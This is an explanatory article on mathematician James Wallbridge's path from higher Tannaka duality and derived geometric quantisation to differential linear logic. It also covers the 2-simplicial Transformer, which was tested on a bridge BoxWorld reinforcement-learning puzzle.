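# James Wallbridge: from higher category theory to machine learning

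## What training and research posts did James Wallbridge have in mathematics?

James Wallbridge is a mathematician who worked first on higher category theory and its uses in geometry and physics, and later, in industry, on machine learning. Wallbridge's doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide is dated 8 July 2011. From 1 August 2013 to 31 December 2017, Wallbridge was a project researcher at the Kavli Institute for the Physics and Mathematics of the Universe (Kavli IPMU), part of the University of Tokyo. Kavli IPMU's alumni page, *James Michael Wallbridge*, gives those dates and lists the current affiliation only as "Company". Later papers name the company as Hitachi, and Wallbridge's co-authors in that period include Daniel Murfet and James Clift.

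A *category* is a collection of objects with arrows, or morphisms, between them that compose end to end. For example, vector spaces and the linear maps between them form a category. A *functor* is a map from one category to another that respects composition. An *infinity-category*, called an (∞,1)-category in Wallbridge's papers, also has arrows between arrows, arrows between those, and so on, and all arrows above the first level are invertible. In the infinity-category of topological spaces, for instance, the arrows are continuous maps, and an arrow between arrows is a deformation of one map into another, which can always be reversed.

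A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable parameters, usually a chain of linear maps, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. *Gradient descent* trains the network by repeatedly measuring its error on examples as a single number, the loss $L(w)$, computing the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moving the parameters $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, $w \mapsto w - \eta\nabla L(w)$. Neural networks and gradient descent do not appear in the mathematics of Wallbridge's first decade, which begins with groups.

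### A thesis between Adelaide and Toulouse

In the acknowledgements of *Higher Tannaka Duality*, Wallbridge (2011) recounts that Mathai Varghese, one of the thesis's two directors, first suggested classical Tannaka duality as a stepping stone towards the geometric Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking geometry and representation theory. The impetus for the thesis itself came around September 2007, when Wallbridge read the habilitation memoir of Bertrand Toën, a French geometer who became the other director. The memoir contained conjectures about a Tannaka duality for infinity-categories, and Wallbridge presents the thesis as one approach to answering them.

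After a visit to Macquarie University in Sydney, Wallbridge moved to Toulouse, and he wrote up much of the work at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. His degree is a PhD in pure mathematics from Adelaide. The examination followed French custom, with two "reporters", Jacob Lurie and Carlos Simpson, assessing the manuscript. Simpson also sat on the jury, with Lawrence Breen of Paris 13, Denis-Charles Cisinski and Joseph Tapia of Toulouse's Paul Sabatier University, and the two thesis directors. The reporters knew the subject unusually well, since Wallbridge took the basic model of higher categories from Simpson's work with André Hirschowitz and relied heavily on Lurie's foundations for the rest.

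### How representations determine a group

A representation of a group $G$ is a vector space on which each element of $G$ acts by an invertible linear map, so that multiplication in the group matches composition of the maps. The representations of $G$ form a category, and the tensor product $V \otimes W$ of any two representations $V$ and $W$ is also a representation. Tannaka showed that one can rebuild a compact group from this category.

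The *fibre functor* $\omega$ takes a representation to its underlying vector space. A tensor-preserving automorphism of $\omega$ assigns to each representation $V$ an invertible linear map $\lambda_V : V \to V$. These maps must commute with all maps of representations, act trivially on the trivial representation, and satisfy $\lambda_{V \otimes W} = \lambda_V \otimes \lambda_W$. Every element of $G$ gives such an automorphism through its action on each $V$, and by the duality, every such automorphism arises this way.

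The nonzero complex numbers under multiplication are a case where one can check this by hand. In any algebraic representation of this group the vector space splits into pieces $V_n$, one for each integer $n$, and the number $t$ acts on $V_n$ as multiplication by $t^n$. So a representation is the same thing as a graded vector space, and tensor products add degrees. Now take a tensor-preserving automorphism $\lambda$. Because it commutes with every map that preserves degree, it must scale all of degree $n$ by one number $c_n$, the same in every representation. Because it respects tensor products,

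$$c_{m+n} = c_m c_n .$$

Hence $c_0 = 1$ and $c_n = c_1^n$, so $c_1$ determines $\lambda$, which is the action of $t = c_1$. Composing two automorphisms multiplies their values of $c_1$, so we recover the original group. Without the tensor condition, the numbers $c_n$ would be independent, and the group would be much larger, with a separate nonzero number for each integer.

The theory covers both recovering a group from its representations and deciding whether a given category with a tensor product is the category of representations of some group. Krein settled the second problem for compact groups. Deligne and Milne's *Tannakian Categories* (1982) became the standard account for groups in algebraic geometry. The category must be abelian (it has well-behaved kernels and quotients), every object must have a dual, and there must be an exact, faithful, tensor-preserving functor to vector spaces.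 The automorphisms of that functor then form an affine group scheme, a group whose elements are the solutions of polynomial equations, and the category is equivalent to the category of representations of that group scheme.

### From groups to group stacks

Grothendieck had used the same idea, with sets in place of vector spaces, to define fundamental groups in settings where loops make no sense. But a fundamental group contains information only about loops. Every loop on an ordinary sphere contracts to a point, although the sphere itself doesn't, so the fundamental group misses part of the sphere's shape. Wallbridge moved to infinity-categories because ordinary categories can't capture this higher-dimensional information.

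The move needs *derived algebraic geometry*, which replaces the rings of algebraic geometry with objects that also carry homotopy-theoretic information. For example, two different lines through the origin of a plane meet in a point, but a line meets itself in the whole line. Ordinary algebraic geometry doesn't record that this second intersection is larger than expected. In the derived version, the functions on the intersection have an extra layer that records this.

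Most of the classical vocabulary then has a counterpart:

| Classical theory | Higher theory |
|---|---|
| Set | Space |
| Abelian group | Spectrum, an object that represents a cohomology theory |
| Commutative ring | $E_\infty$-ring, whose multiplication commutes up to a coherent system of deformations |
| Finite-dimensional vector space | Perfect module, meaning one that has a dual |
| Abelian category | Stable infinity-category; chain complexes are the model case |
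| Affine group scheme | Affine group stack, which has a space of points, with a group law, over each ring |

For an $E_\infty$-ring $R$, the representations of a group stack $G$ on perfect $R$-modules form an infinity-category with a tensor product and a fibre functor. The first part of Wallbridge's theorem is that maps between the group stacks in question correspond exactly to maps in the other direction between their representation categories with fibre functors.

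Recognition is harder, and here the strength of the result depends on a choice of Grothendieck topology, which is a rule for what counts as covering a ring by other rings. Wallbridge uses three. In the finite topology the theorem is a full equivalence, over any $E_\infty$-ring: an infinity-category with a fibre functor meets the definition of "finite Tannakian" if and only if it is the representation category of a finite group stack. For the flat topology, $R$ must have no homotopy in negative degrees, and the theorem runs one way only. Representation categories of flat group stacks meet the definition, but the theorem doesn't include the converse, which is the half one wants when starting from a category and looking for a group. The positive topology has the same one-way statement under a stricter condition on $R$. (A looser sentence in the thesis introduction, just after the theorem, has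 the equivalence in all three cases. The numbered clauses are more careful and are presumably the ones to trust.)

A second caveat is that the theorem was conditional in July 2011, because the thesis's proofs of all three cases depend on a conjecture. The conjecture would identify the $R$-algebras with certain functors from the infinity-category of $R$-modules to itself.

Wallbridge put the duality into a paper in 2012, and Gauthier (2018) explains how that version works in *Higher Tannaka and Beyond*. Maps from the classifying stack $BG$ to the stack of perfect modules are exactly the representations of $G$, while maps from a single point are just perfect modules. The fibre functor $\omega$ compares the two, and its tensor-preserving endomorphisms give back $G$. This requires the endomorphisms to form an affine group stack, and Gauthier identifies two non-trivial facts behind that. The first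 reduces the problem to endomorphisms of a module $M$ with a dual $M^\vee$, where the functions form the free algebra on $M \otimes M^\vee$. The second is that every tensor-preserving endomorphism is invertible. The multiplicative group example shows this in a simple case, where $c_n c_{-n} = c_0 = 1$, so no $c_n$ can be zero. Gauthier does not list the conjecture from the thesis among these facts, which suggests that at least this step of the 2012 paper does not depend on it.

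The paper applies its results to perfect complexes on a finite CW complex, a space glued together from finitely many discs. A perfect complex attaches a perfect module to each point of the space, with a coherent way of carrying it along paths. Keeping only the module at a chosen base point gives a fibre functor. The dual group stack is an algebraic stand-in for the loops at that point, including their higher homotopy.

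In the thesis, Wallbridge describes a close relationship, over fields, between his work and Toën's *schematic homotopy types*, which are stacks that encode the shape of a space algebraically. In *Θ-Categories and Tannakian duality* (2025), Nuiten and Toën list Wallbridge with Lurie and Isamu Iwanari among those who proved actual duality statements for infinity-categories. But they add that, outside characteristic zero, results built on $E_\infty$-algebras do not relate well to schematic homotopy types.

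The difficulty comes from symmetric powers. In characteristic zero, one gets the symmetric power of $V$ from $V^{\otimes n}$ by averaging over the $n!$ permutations of the factors. In characteristic $p$, one can't divide by $n!$ once $n \geq p$, and two constructions that agree in characteristic zero give different results. For example, when $V = k$ is a field of characteristic 2 and $n = 2$, the derived symmetric square is one-dimensional, but the $E_\infty$ version has the homology of the two-element group, which is one-dimensional in every degree from zero upward. Sheaves on a stack come with the derived symmetric power, which can't be reconstructed from tensor products alone.

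Nuiten and Toën therefore work with Θ-categories. A Θ-category is, roughly, an infinity-category with a tensor product and a specification of its free commutative algebras. With this extra structure they prove a duality over base rings of any characteristic, and the dual stacks are essentially the schematic homotopy types. They concede that their main theorem still has some unnatural conditions. Their criticism of relying on the tensor product alone applies to Toën's own proposal of 2000 as much as to Wallbridge's theorem. Wallbridge's result remains a valid theorem about $E_\infty$-rings, but in positive characteristic it doesn't provide the link to schematic homotopy types that the original programme called for.

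### From Toulouse to Tokyo

No thesis page, staff page or paper documents a post for Wallbridge between July 2011 and August 2013. Schreiber (2012), in *CATS 4*, lists J. Wallbridge, without an affiliation, among the invited speakers at a conference on higher categorical structures in Luminy, near Marseille, on 2–7 July 2012. Wallbridge also did research at Harvard University and the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics at some point, since a later paper thanks both, but the paper doesn't date either stay or mention a position.

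In September 2013, Kavli IPMU News' *Our Team* (2013) introduced Wallbridge as a postdoc in mathematics at the Tokyo institute. Wallbridge's research statement there was about a problem in physics: what it means to "geometrically quantise" a classical field theory and so construct the corresponding quantum field theory. Wallbridge wanted to use derived algebraic geometry and higher categories, and hoped partly to make progress on theories that had so far resisted quantisation.

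Geometric quantisation is a method for getting from classical mechanics to quantum mechanics. It starts with a manifold of possible classical states, which carries a closed 2-form $\omega$ (a different $\omega$ from the fibre functor), and aims to produce a vector space. The method attaches a complex line to each point of the manifold, with a connection, which is a rule for carrying vectors from one line to another along paths. The curvature of this connection must equal $\omega$. The sections of the line bundle, which pick one vector from each line, form the "prequantum" vector space.

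Such a bundle exists only if $\omega$ is integral, by the *Weil–Kostant theorem*. For a spinning particle, the manifold is a sphere, and in suitable units its area must therefore be $2\pi k$ for a whole number $k$. After a further step that reduces the prequantum space, the quantum system has $k+1$ dimensions and spin $k/2$. From this point of view, the rule that spin comes in half-integer steps is an integrality condition on a 2-form.

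Smooth manifolds are too narrow a setting for field theory, where the relevant space is typically the set of solutions to some equations, modulo symmetries. Solution sets can be badly behaved intersections, such as the intersection of a line with itself. Quotients by symmetries can also be badly behaved. For example, rotations of the plane fix the origin, and the quotient has a bad point there. In *Derived smooth stacks and prequantum categories*, Wallbridge (2016) extends the class of spaces first to derived manifolds, which handle the intersections, and then to derived smooth Artin stacks, which also handle the quotients.

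Wallbridge shifts closed $(p+1)$-forms on these spaces by $n$ cohomological degrees, adapting an idea from the work of Pantev, Toën, Vaquié and Vezzosi in algebraic geometry. He then uses *gerbes* in place of line bundles. One builds a gerbe by gluing with line bundles where two patches overlap, just as one builds a line bundle by gluing with functions, and higher gerbes continue the pattern. Wallbridge proves that a $(p+n-1)$-gerbe with $p$ levels of connection data and the given form as its curvature exists exactly when the form is integral. For $p = 1$ and $n = 0$, this gerbe is an ordinary line bundle with a connection, and on a smooth manifold the theorem is Weil and Kostant's.

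Wallbridge uses the gerbe to construct a functor to complex-linear $(\infty, p+n-1)$-categories, for $p > 0$ and $p + n > 0$. When $p = 1$ and $n = 0$, the output is a chain complex of vector spaces, which replaces the space of sections. Larger values give the categories and higher categories required for an *extended* quantum field theory, which assigns a vector space to each slice of spacetime one dimension lower, and a category or higher category to pieces of even lower dimension.

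The paper completes only a first stage of the 2013 aim. It generalises the prequantum space but omits the step that cuts that space down, and Wallbridge leaves the application to actual field theories for later work. He had presented the integrality theorem at Luminy in July 2012, before the Tokyo job. Safronov (2020), who worked on the same problem, cites the paper in *Shifted geometric quantization*.

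The other paper from these years lays groundwork for the same project. The fields of a field theory form infinite-dimensional vector spaces, but standard homological algebra assumes an abelian category, which these spaces generally don't form. For example, the inclusion of the summable sequences $\ell^1$ into the square-summable sequences $\ell^2$ has zero kernel, and its cokernel among Banach spaces is also zero because $\ell^1$ is dense in $\ell^2$. In an abelian category, the map would therefore be an isomorphism, but it isn't one, since some square-summable sequences aren't summable.

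Wallbridge (2015), in *Homotopy theory in a quasi-abelian category*, uses weaker axioms that allow such maps. The main theorem is that, under two further technical conditions, chain complexes in quasi-abelian categories carry a *Quillen model structure*, a standard framework for treating certain maps as if they were invertible. This structure yields an infinity-category. The result covers complete bornological vector spaces, which have a notion of bounded set in place of a topology. It makes it possible to use the Chevalley–Eilenberg resolution, which computes derived quotients by a Lie algebra of symmetries, and the Koszul resolution, which computes derived intersections, in infinite dimensions. Physicists call the extra variables in these constructions ghosts and antifields, and had long used them to quantise gauge theories.

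Wallbridge acknowledges that the theorem overlaps with an earlier model structure on bounded complexes and with recent work by others that arrives at the same model structures with different proofs. Wallbridge adds the narrower set of axioms, which all the intended examples satisfy and which makes modules and algebras easier to handle. The text of December 2018, a year after the Tokyo post ended, lists Wallbridge's affiliations as Kavli IPMU and Hitachi's Central Research Laboratory.

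## How did Wallbridge come to work with Daniel Murfet and James Clift?

The earliest document linking Wallbridge to either of his later co-authors is his November 2018 logic paper, *Jets and differential linear logic* (Wallbridge, 2018). It builds on a paper that James Clift and Daniel Murfet first posted in January 2017, and in it Wallbridge thanks Murfet, a mathematician in Melbourne, for comments. How they first made contact is undocumented.

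The 2018 paper also gives Wallbridge's affiliation as the Hitachi Central Research Laboratory in Tokyo, eleven months after the Kavli IPMU post ended. No document gives the start date, job title or duties of the Hitachi post. The acknowledgements name a Kazuo Yano next to Murfet. Hitachi's *Kazuo YANO, D.Eng* describes a Fellow of the company who became known for semiconductor research and moved in 2003 to sensors and the analysis of large data sets. This is probably the same Yano, which would mean that a senior colleague read the work.

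It is also unclear how long he stayed. The paper's December 2019 revision has no affiliation, and the Kavli IPMU alumni page, last updated in April 2025, doesn't list an employer.

### Linear logic

In ordinary logic, one can use a premise any number of times in a proof, or ignore it. In Jean-Yves Girard's *linear logic* (1987), $A \vdash B$ means that one can get $B$ by using $A$ exactly once. An exclamation mark lifts this restriction. Given $!A$, one can copy it (*contraction*), discard it (*weakening*), or turn it into a single ordinary $A$ (*dereliction*).

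Proofs in this logic correspond to programs, with the premise as input and the conclusion as output. For example, a program that repeats a string of bits, turning $S$ into $SS$, uses its input twice, so the premise has to carry the exclamation mark.

One way to study such programs is to interpret each formula as a vector space and each proof as a linear map. Two premises side by side become a tensor product $A \otimes B$, and the formula $A \multimap B$ ("$A$ used once gives $B$") becomes the space of linear maps from $A$ to $B$. The difficult part is the exclamation mark, because copying a vector, $a \mapsto a \otimes a$, isn't linear. Doubling $a$ multiplies the result by four. So $!A$ has to be a larger space than $A$, chosen so that copying becomes linear.

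### How Clift and Murfet differentiate a proof

*Cofree coalgebras and differential linear logic* (Clift and Murfet, 2017) uses a construction by Moss Sweedler for this larger space. A *coalgebra* is a vector space with compatible linear maps for copying and discarding. The *cofree coalgebra* $!V$ is universal over $V$, meaning that any (cocommutative) coalgebra with a linear map to $V$ maps into $!V$ in exactly one compatible way.

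For each point $P$ of $V$, the space $!V$ contains an element written $|\emptyset\rangle_P$. These elements are linearly independent, even when the points themselves are multiples of one another, so the rule $|\emptyset\rangle_P \mapsto |\emptyset\rangle_P \otimes |\emptyset\rangle_P$ extends to a linear map without contradiction. But $!V$ also contains an element $|v\rangle_P$ for each point $P$ and direction $v$, and others with several directions. When $V$ is finite-dimensional, each element acts on polynomial functions $f$ on $V$:

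$$|\emptyset\rangle_P : f \mapsto f(P), \qquad |v\rangle_P : f \mapsto \partial_v f(P),$$

and each further direction adds a further derivative.

Nobody put these derivatives in by hand. A point together with a direction defines a small two-dimensional coalgebra with a linear map to $V$ (it is dual to the numbers $a + b\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2 = 0$), and the universal property then forces $!V$ to have a place for it. The rules of calculus come along too. Copying $|v\rangle_P$ gives

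$$|v\rangle_P \otimes |\emptyset\rangle_P + |\emptyset\rangle_P \otimes |v\rangle_P ,$$

which is the product rule, and discarding $|v\rangle_P$ gives zero, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

*Differential linear logic*, which grew out of work by Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier, adds mirror images of the rules for the exclamation mark. The most important is *codereliction*, which turns a proof with premise $!A$ into a proof with premise $A$, so a program that may use its input many times becomes one that uses it exactly once. In the vector-space model, codereliction is the map $v \mapsto |v\rangle_0$, and applying the program to $|v\rangle_0$ gives its derivative at zero in the direction $v$. To differentiate at another point $P$, one first uses the *cocontraction* rule to merge $|v\rangle_0$ with $|\emptyset\rangle_P$, which gives $|v\rangle_P$.

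For example, a program that computes $x^3$ uses its input three times. Its derivative at $P$ in the direction $v$ is $3P^2v$, in which $v$ occurs once and $P$ twice. The factor is 3 because $v$ can replace $P$ in any one of the three uses.

This also works for programs that don't compute with numbers. For the program that repeats a string, Clift and Murfet justify the answer informally by multiplying strings as if they were numbers. If the input changes from $S$ to $S + tT$, where $t$ is tiny, the output becomes $SS + t(ST + TS)$ plus a term in $t^2$ that is small enough to ignore. So the derivative at $S$ in the direction of $T$ is $ST + TS$. The sum of two strings makes sense in the model, even though it isn't a string. There, a bit string stands for an operation that takes two linear maps, one for 0 and one for 1, and composes them in the order of the bits. If 0 stands for a matrix $X$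 and 1 for a matrix $Y$, repeating the string 0 gives $X^2$, and the derivative in the direction of the string 1 is $XY + YX$, the same as the derivative of $X^2$ in the direction $Y$ in ordinary matrix calculus.

The general theorem is that cofree coalgebras over any algebraically closed field of characteristic zero give a model of all of differential linear logic. Clift and Murfet began the project after Kazushige Terui asked them whether this was true. They say that the proof is elementary and that other models already existed, and they see their main contribution as the worked examples and a further theorem about a differentiable programming calculus. Their model is attractive because it has explicit formulas, but they acknowledge that it hides the smoothness of the maps, so connecting these derivatives with the usual ones takes extra work even over the complex numbers.

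### Jets in place of vectors

Wallbridge starts from smoothness and describes his approach as "a smooth generalization" of Clift and Murfet's. He replaces the single vector space with a *vector bundle*, which attaches a vector space to each point of a smooth manifold $M$ so that the spaces vary smoothly. A formula now stands for the bundle's sections, each of which picks one vector at every point. If $M$ is the real line and the vector space at each point is one-dimensional, the sections are smooth functions $f(x)$.

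For the exclamation mark, he first tries *jets*. The jet of a function at a point is the list of its value and all its derivatives there. For $f(x) = x^3$ it is

$$j(f)(x) = (x^3,\ 3x^2,\ 6x,\ 6,\ 0,\ 0, \dots),$$

and at $x = 2$ this is $(8, 12, 12, 6, 0, \dots)$. The Taylor expansion $f(2+h) = 8 + 12h + 6h^2 + h^3$ contains the same information, with each derivative divided by a factorial.

Every linear differential operator comes from exactly one linear map out of jets. For example, if we write a jet as $(a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots)$, the operator that sends $f$ to $f'' + xf'$ comes from the map $a_2 + x a_1$, which is linear in the jet's entries. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 2$, it gives $12 + 2 \cdot 12 = 36$. Applying a second operator requires derivatives of the first operator's output, and a canonical map from jets to jets of jets provides them. So a premise $!A$ gives access to all the input's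 derivatives here, whereas in Clift and Murfet's programs it gave repeated use of an input.

A differential equation can also be written as conditions on jets. The equation $f'' + f = 0$ becomes the condition $a_2 + a_0 = 0$, and differentiating it gives $a_3 + a_1 = 0$, $a_4 + a_2 = 0$ and so on. Wallbridge draws on a 1986 result of Michal Marvan to identify linear partial differential equations, once all these consequences are included, with the coalgebras of the jet construction.

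The two versions of the paper disagree about how much jets achieve on their own. In 2018 Wallbridge stated as a theorem that they already give a model of differential linear logic, though "a rather degenerate or canonical" one. Such a model must satisfy

$$!(A \times B) \cong {!A} \otimes {!B},$$

and jets don't. The jet of a pair of functions is a pair of jets, which belongs to the direct sum. The mismatch shows up in a simple count: for functions of one variable, a jet cut off after the second derivative has three entries, so a pair of them has six, while the tensor product has nine. The 2018 proof constructs a map out of the direct sum and then treats it as a map out of the tensor product. In the revised version Wallbridge states that the isomorphism fails for the tensor product, and he keeps only a weaker structure based on direct sums. He credits anonymous referees with significant improvements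 to the paper, without saying which. *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* published it in 2020.

### Adding non-linear operators

Jets alone also exclude every non-linear operator. The operator $f \mapsto f f'$, for instance, corresponds to the product $a_0 a_1$, which isn't linear in the jet. To include such operators, Wallbridge adapts a model by Richard Blute, Ehrhard and Christine Tasson built on *convenient vector spaces*. These are complete bornological spaces, the kind of infinite-dimensional space he meant to handle in his earlier paper on quasi-abelian categories.

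In this construction $!_\delta$, each section $s$ gets its own element $\delta_s$, which evaluates a function of sections at $s$. It plays the role of $|\emptyset\rangle_P$. A linear map out of the space that these elements span (after completion) is the same thing as a smooth, possibly non-linear map out of the original space. Codereliction is now a limit of difference quotients,

$$s \mapsto \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\delta_{hs} - \delta_0}{h},$$

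so the connection with ordinary calculus is in plain view. If $M$ is a single point, this is exactly the earlier model.

Wallbridge then applies the two constructions in succession, first taking jets and then forming the elements $\delta$. Maps out of the result are smooth functions of a jet, which is to say non-linear differential operators, and the derivative of an operator measures how its output responds when the input function varies. For $f \mapsto ff'$, a variation of $f$ in the direction $g$ gives

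$$\frac{d}{dh}\Big|_{h=0} (f + hg)(f' + hg') = f g' + g f' .$$

With $f = x^3$ and $g = x$, this is $4x^3$. The paper's main theorem is that the combined construction is a full model of differential linear logic.

The codereliction for the combined construction sends $s$ to the same limit as before, with $j(s)$ in place of $s$. It isn't obvious that this map is an arrow in Wallbridge's category, because arrows there have to be linear over functions on $M$, and taking jets is linear only over constants. For example, $j(x \cdot 1) = (x, 1, 0, \dots)$, whereas $x \cdot j(1) = (x, 0, 0, \dots)$. The formula for the derivative of an operator is ordinary calculus and doesn't depend on whether the codereliction is an arrow.

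The closing example is from field theory, the subject of Wallbridge's research in Tokyo. A *Lagrangian* assigns to a field a density that depends only on the field's jet at each point, and the integral of this density is the action. Setting the derivative of the action to zero gives the field's equations of motion. For a scalar field $\phi$ on a curved space, Wallbridge uses this method to recover, up to constant factors, Laplace's equation $\Delta\phi = 0$, Poisson's equation $\Delta\phi = f$, and the non-linear equation $\Delta\phi = -V'(\phi)$.

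The introduction points towards machine learning instead. Wallbridge suggests a "differential equation search", which would use gradients to look for an equation connecting given input and output boundary conditions. The search needs a space of equations in which one can differentiate, which the model is meant to supply. He compares the idea to searching among programs for one that meets given constraints, and treats the automated design of neural networks as a special case. The paper contains no algorithm or experiment for this, and Wallbridge writes that the logical rules behind the combined construction need more work. Still, he was interested in machine learning before the first joint paper, since the 2018 reference list already includes papers on neural networks with external memory, on architecture search and on learning differential equations from data.

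### What the dates show

Murfet's interest in the combination is older. His website, The Rising Sea, lists a talk he gave with Huiyi Hu in Melbourne in June 2016, "Linear logic and deep learning". It also lists a talk on derivatives of proofs that he gave with Clift in May 2017. Clift completed a master's thesis on Turing machines and differential linear logic in October 2017, and he and Murfet released two preprints on Turing machines in May 2018.

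Wallbridge and Murfet could have met earlier, in September 2016, when Murfet gave a talk and a three-lecture minicourse at the IPMU, where Wallbridge then held his research post. The talk was about matrix factorisations, an algebraic tool that Murfet uses in topological field theory, so its subject was close to Wallbridge's own work on quantum fields. But the list of talks that records the visit doesn't mention Wallbridge until the joint papers, and it includes no account of how the three came to work together.

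The first of those papers, on the 2-simplicial Transformer, dates from September 2019, ten months after Wallbridge thanked Murfet in print. "Geometry of Program Synthesis" followed in October 2020. The most likely explanation is that linear logic brought them together and that Murfet was the link, since he was already working with Clift and Wallbridge thanked him but not Clift in the jets paper. This is an inference from the dates and acknowledgements, which don't show whether Wallbridge took up linear logic because he knew Murfet or got to know Murfet through linear logic.

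## What neural networks did Wallbridge help design?

Wallbridge helped design two neural networks, both variants of the *Transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models. He built the first with Clift, Dmitry Doryn and Murfet, and *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer* (2019) introduced it. The paper lists the four names alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did what. The second is TransLOB, a predictor of share prices that Wallbridge published alone in March 2020.

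### How attention works

A Transformer represents each item in its input, such as a word or a square on a game board, as a vector, and updates that vector with information from the other items. It multiplies the vector of item $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The update is a weighted sum of values:

$$v_i' = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{s} e^{q_i \cdot k_s}}\, v_j .$$

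The fractions are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. Item $j$ gets a large weight when its key points in a similar direction to item $i$'s query. With two items, whose scores $q_i \cdot k_j$ are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A small feedforward network processes the sum, and the Transformer adds the result to the old vector. Most Transformers run several attention computations in parallel, called *heads*, each with different matrices.

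Each score compares only two items. In the version of the paper for ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2020) illustrate this limitation with a block that rests on two others and falls if either is removed. That relation involves all three blocks and is awkward to express as relations between pairs.

### Attention between three items

Topologists call an edge between two points a 1-simplex and a triangle a 2-simplex, hence the name of the network. It keeps ordinary attention and adds a second kind, in which each item has a query $p_i$, two keys $l_i^1$ and $l_i^2$, and a value $u_i$. The extra contribution to item $i$ is a sum over pairs:

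$$\sum_{j,k} \alpha_{jk}\, B(u_j \otimes u_k), \qquad \alpha_{jk} = \frac{\exp(T_{jk})}{\sum_{s,t} \exp(T_{st})}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{jk}$ again add up to one. The score $T_{jk}$ is the *unsigned scalar triple product* of the query $p_i$ with the keys $l_j^1$ and $l_k^2$, which uses only dot products and lengths:

$$\langle a,b,c\rangle = \big\| (a\cdot b)\,c - (a\cdot c)\,b + (b\cdot c)\,a \big\| .$$

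Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length one. If they are at right angles to each other, all three dot products are zero and so is the score. If $a = b$ and $c$ is at right angles to both, only $a \cdot b = 1$ survives, which leaves the length of $c$, so the score is 1. In general, for unit vectors,

$$\langle a,b,c\rangle^2 = 1 - 36V^2,$$

where $V$ is the volume of the tetrahedron with corners at the origin and at the tips of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The score is highest when the tetrahedron is flat, that is, when the three vectors lie in one plane.

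If the two keys of a pair are parallel, the tetrahedron is flat for every query, so the query's direction doesn't matter. In ordinary attention, this happens only when a key is zero.

The values also combine differently, through the tensor product $u_j \otimes u_k$, which lists every entry of $u_j$ multiplied by every entry of $u_k$. A learned linear map $B$ then condenses this list into a single vector. If one entry of $u_j$ marks a feature of item $j$ and one entry of $u_k$ marks a feature of item $k$, their product is non-zero only when both features are present, so multiplication can act as a logical "and". In vector-space models of linear logic, a program with two inputs likewise works on their tensor product. Clift and colleagues cite both Clift and Murfet's coalgebra paper and Wallbridge's jets paper as inspiration.

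Three-way attention takes more computation than ordinary attention, because $N$ items form $N^3$ triples but only $N^2$ pairs. Wallbridge and his co-authors therefore add $M$ *virtual entities*, extra items that first collect information from the whole input by ordinary attention. Only virtual entities can serve as $j$ and $k$, so the number of triples falls to $NM^2$, which is about $N^2$ if $M$ is about $\sqrt{N}$. In their experiment $N$ was 40 and $M$ was 2, so each three-way head scored 160 triples instead of 64,000.

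### Keys, locks and linear logic

The test was a puzzle game for a *reinforcement-learning agent*, a network that learns by trial and error from rewards. In BoxWorld, which Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues had devised, the player walks around a grid, picks up a coloured key and opens locked boxes that contain further keys. Each key works once, and the goal is to open the box that contains a white Gem. In the new variant, *bridge BoxWorld*, the Gem's box has two locks, so the player must follow two chains of boxes, each starting from a loose key.

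Suppose the loose keys are red and blue, the red key opens a box with a green key, the blue key opens a box with a yellow key, and the Gem needs green and yellow. If $R$ stands for "a red key is obtainable", and so on, the puzzle is a list of axioms in linear logic:

$$R, \quad B, \quad R \multimap G, \quad B \multimap Y, \quad G \otimes Y \multimap \text{Gem}.$$

A winning strategy is then a proof that the Gem is obtainable. A *bridge* is a box that leads from one chain to the other, such as $R \multimap Y$. A player who opens it uses up the red key, can never get the green one, and loses. In ordinary logic the bridge would be harmless, because $R$ would still be available afterwards.

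Two boxes have red locks, so one of them must be the bridge. Two boxes contain yellow keys, so the bridge must also be one of those. Only one box has both a red lock and a yellow key, so that box is the bridge.

Clift and colleagues compared a "relational" agent, which had only two ordinary attention heads, with a "simplicial" agent, which had the same two plus one three-way head. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the Gem and lost 1 point for opening a bridge, which also ended the game. Any other box or loose key earned them 1 point. Half the puzzles contained a bridge. The team trained four copies of each agent for up to 5.5 billion time steps.

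As a check, Wallbridge and his coauthors first trained the relational agent on standard BoxWorld, where it solved over 93% of the puzzles. On the bridge version, both kinds of agent stalled for a while at a success rate of 85%. A player can't lose a puzzle without a bridge, so the agents were solving about 70% of the puzzles that had one. The researchers attribute the plateau mainly to success on the shortest puzzles. The final success rates appear only as training curves, but averaged over the four runs, the simplicial agent had a clear advantage. Two further relational agents, with four rounds of attention instead of two, never got above 85%.

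The simplicial agent trained more slowly than the relational agent, at about 14,000 frames per second against 19,000, but it still performed better when Clift and colleagues adjusted for time. A harder objection is that it was also larger. Its three-way head used vectors with 48 entries, so on the published description $B$ alone has $48^3 = 110{,}592$ weights that the relational agent lacks. Comparison with the deeper relational agents doesn't settle whether those weights made the difference, because the rounds of attention in this design share their weights, so adding rounds adds computation but not parameters.

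The authors looked inside their best simplicial agent to see whether it used the new attention. In one position, one virtual entity had collected information mainly from a particular lock and the other mainly from the corresponding key. The three-way head passed the product of the two to one of the Gem's locks. But in a typical step most squares drew on the same pair of virtual entities, and the exceptions were mainly the Gem's locks, the player and the inventory. The authors call this analysis anecdotal and leave open whether the agent was reasoning logically. They also acknowledge that they tested only a few virtual entities and a single three-way head, and the ICLR version describes their results as "preliminary evidence". That description seems right, because they ran each agent only four times, in a single game designed around the kind of relation the network was meant to capture.

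### Three-way attention in language models

Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, applied the idea to language models in *Fast and Simplex*. They regarded the 2019 paper as the first work on attention that relates more than two items at once. Because good training text is becoming scarce, they wanted models to learn more from each *token*, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one item.

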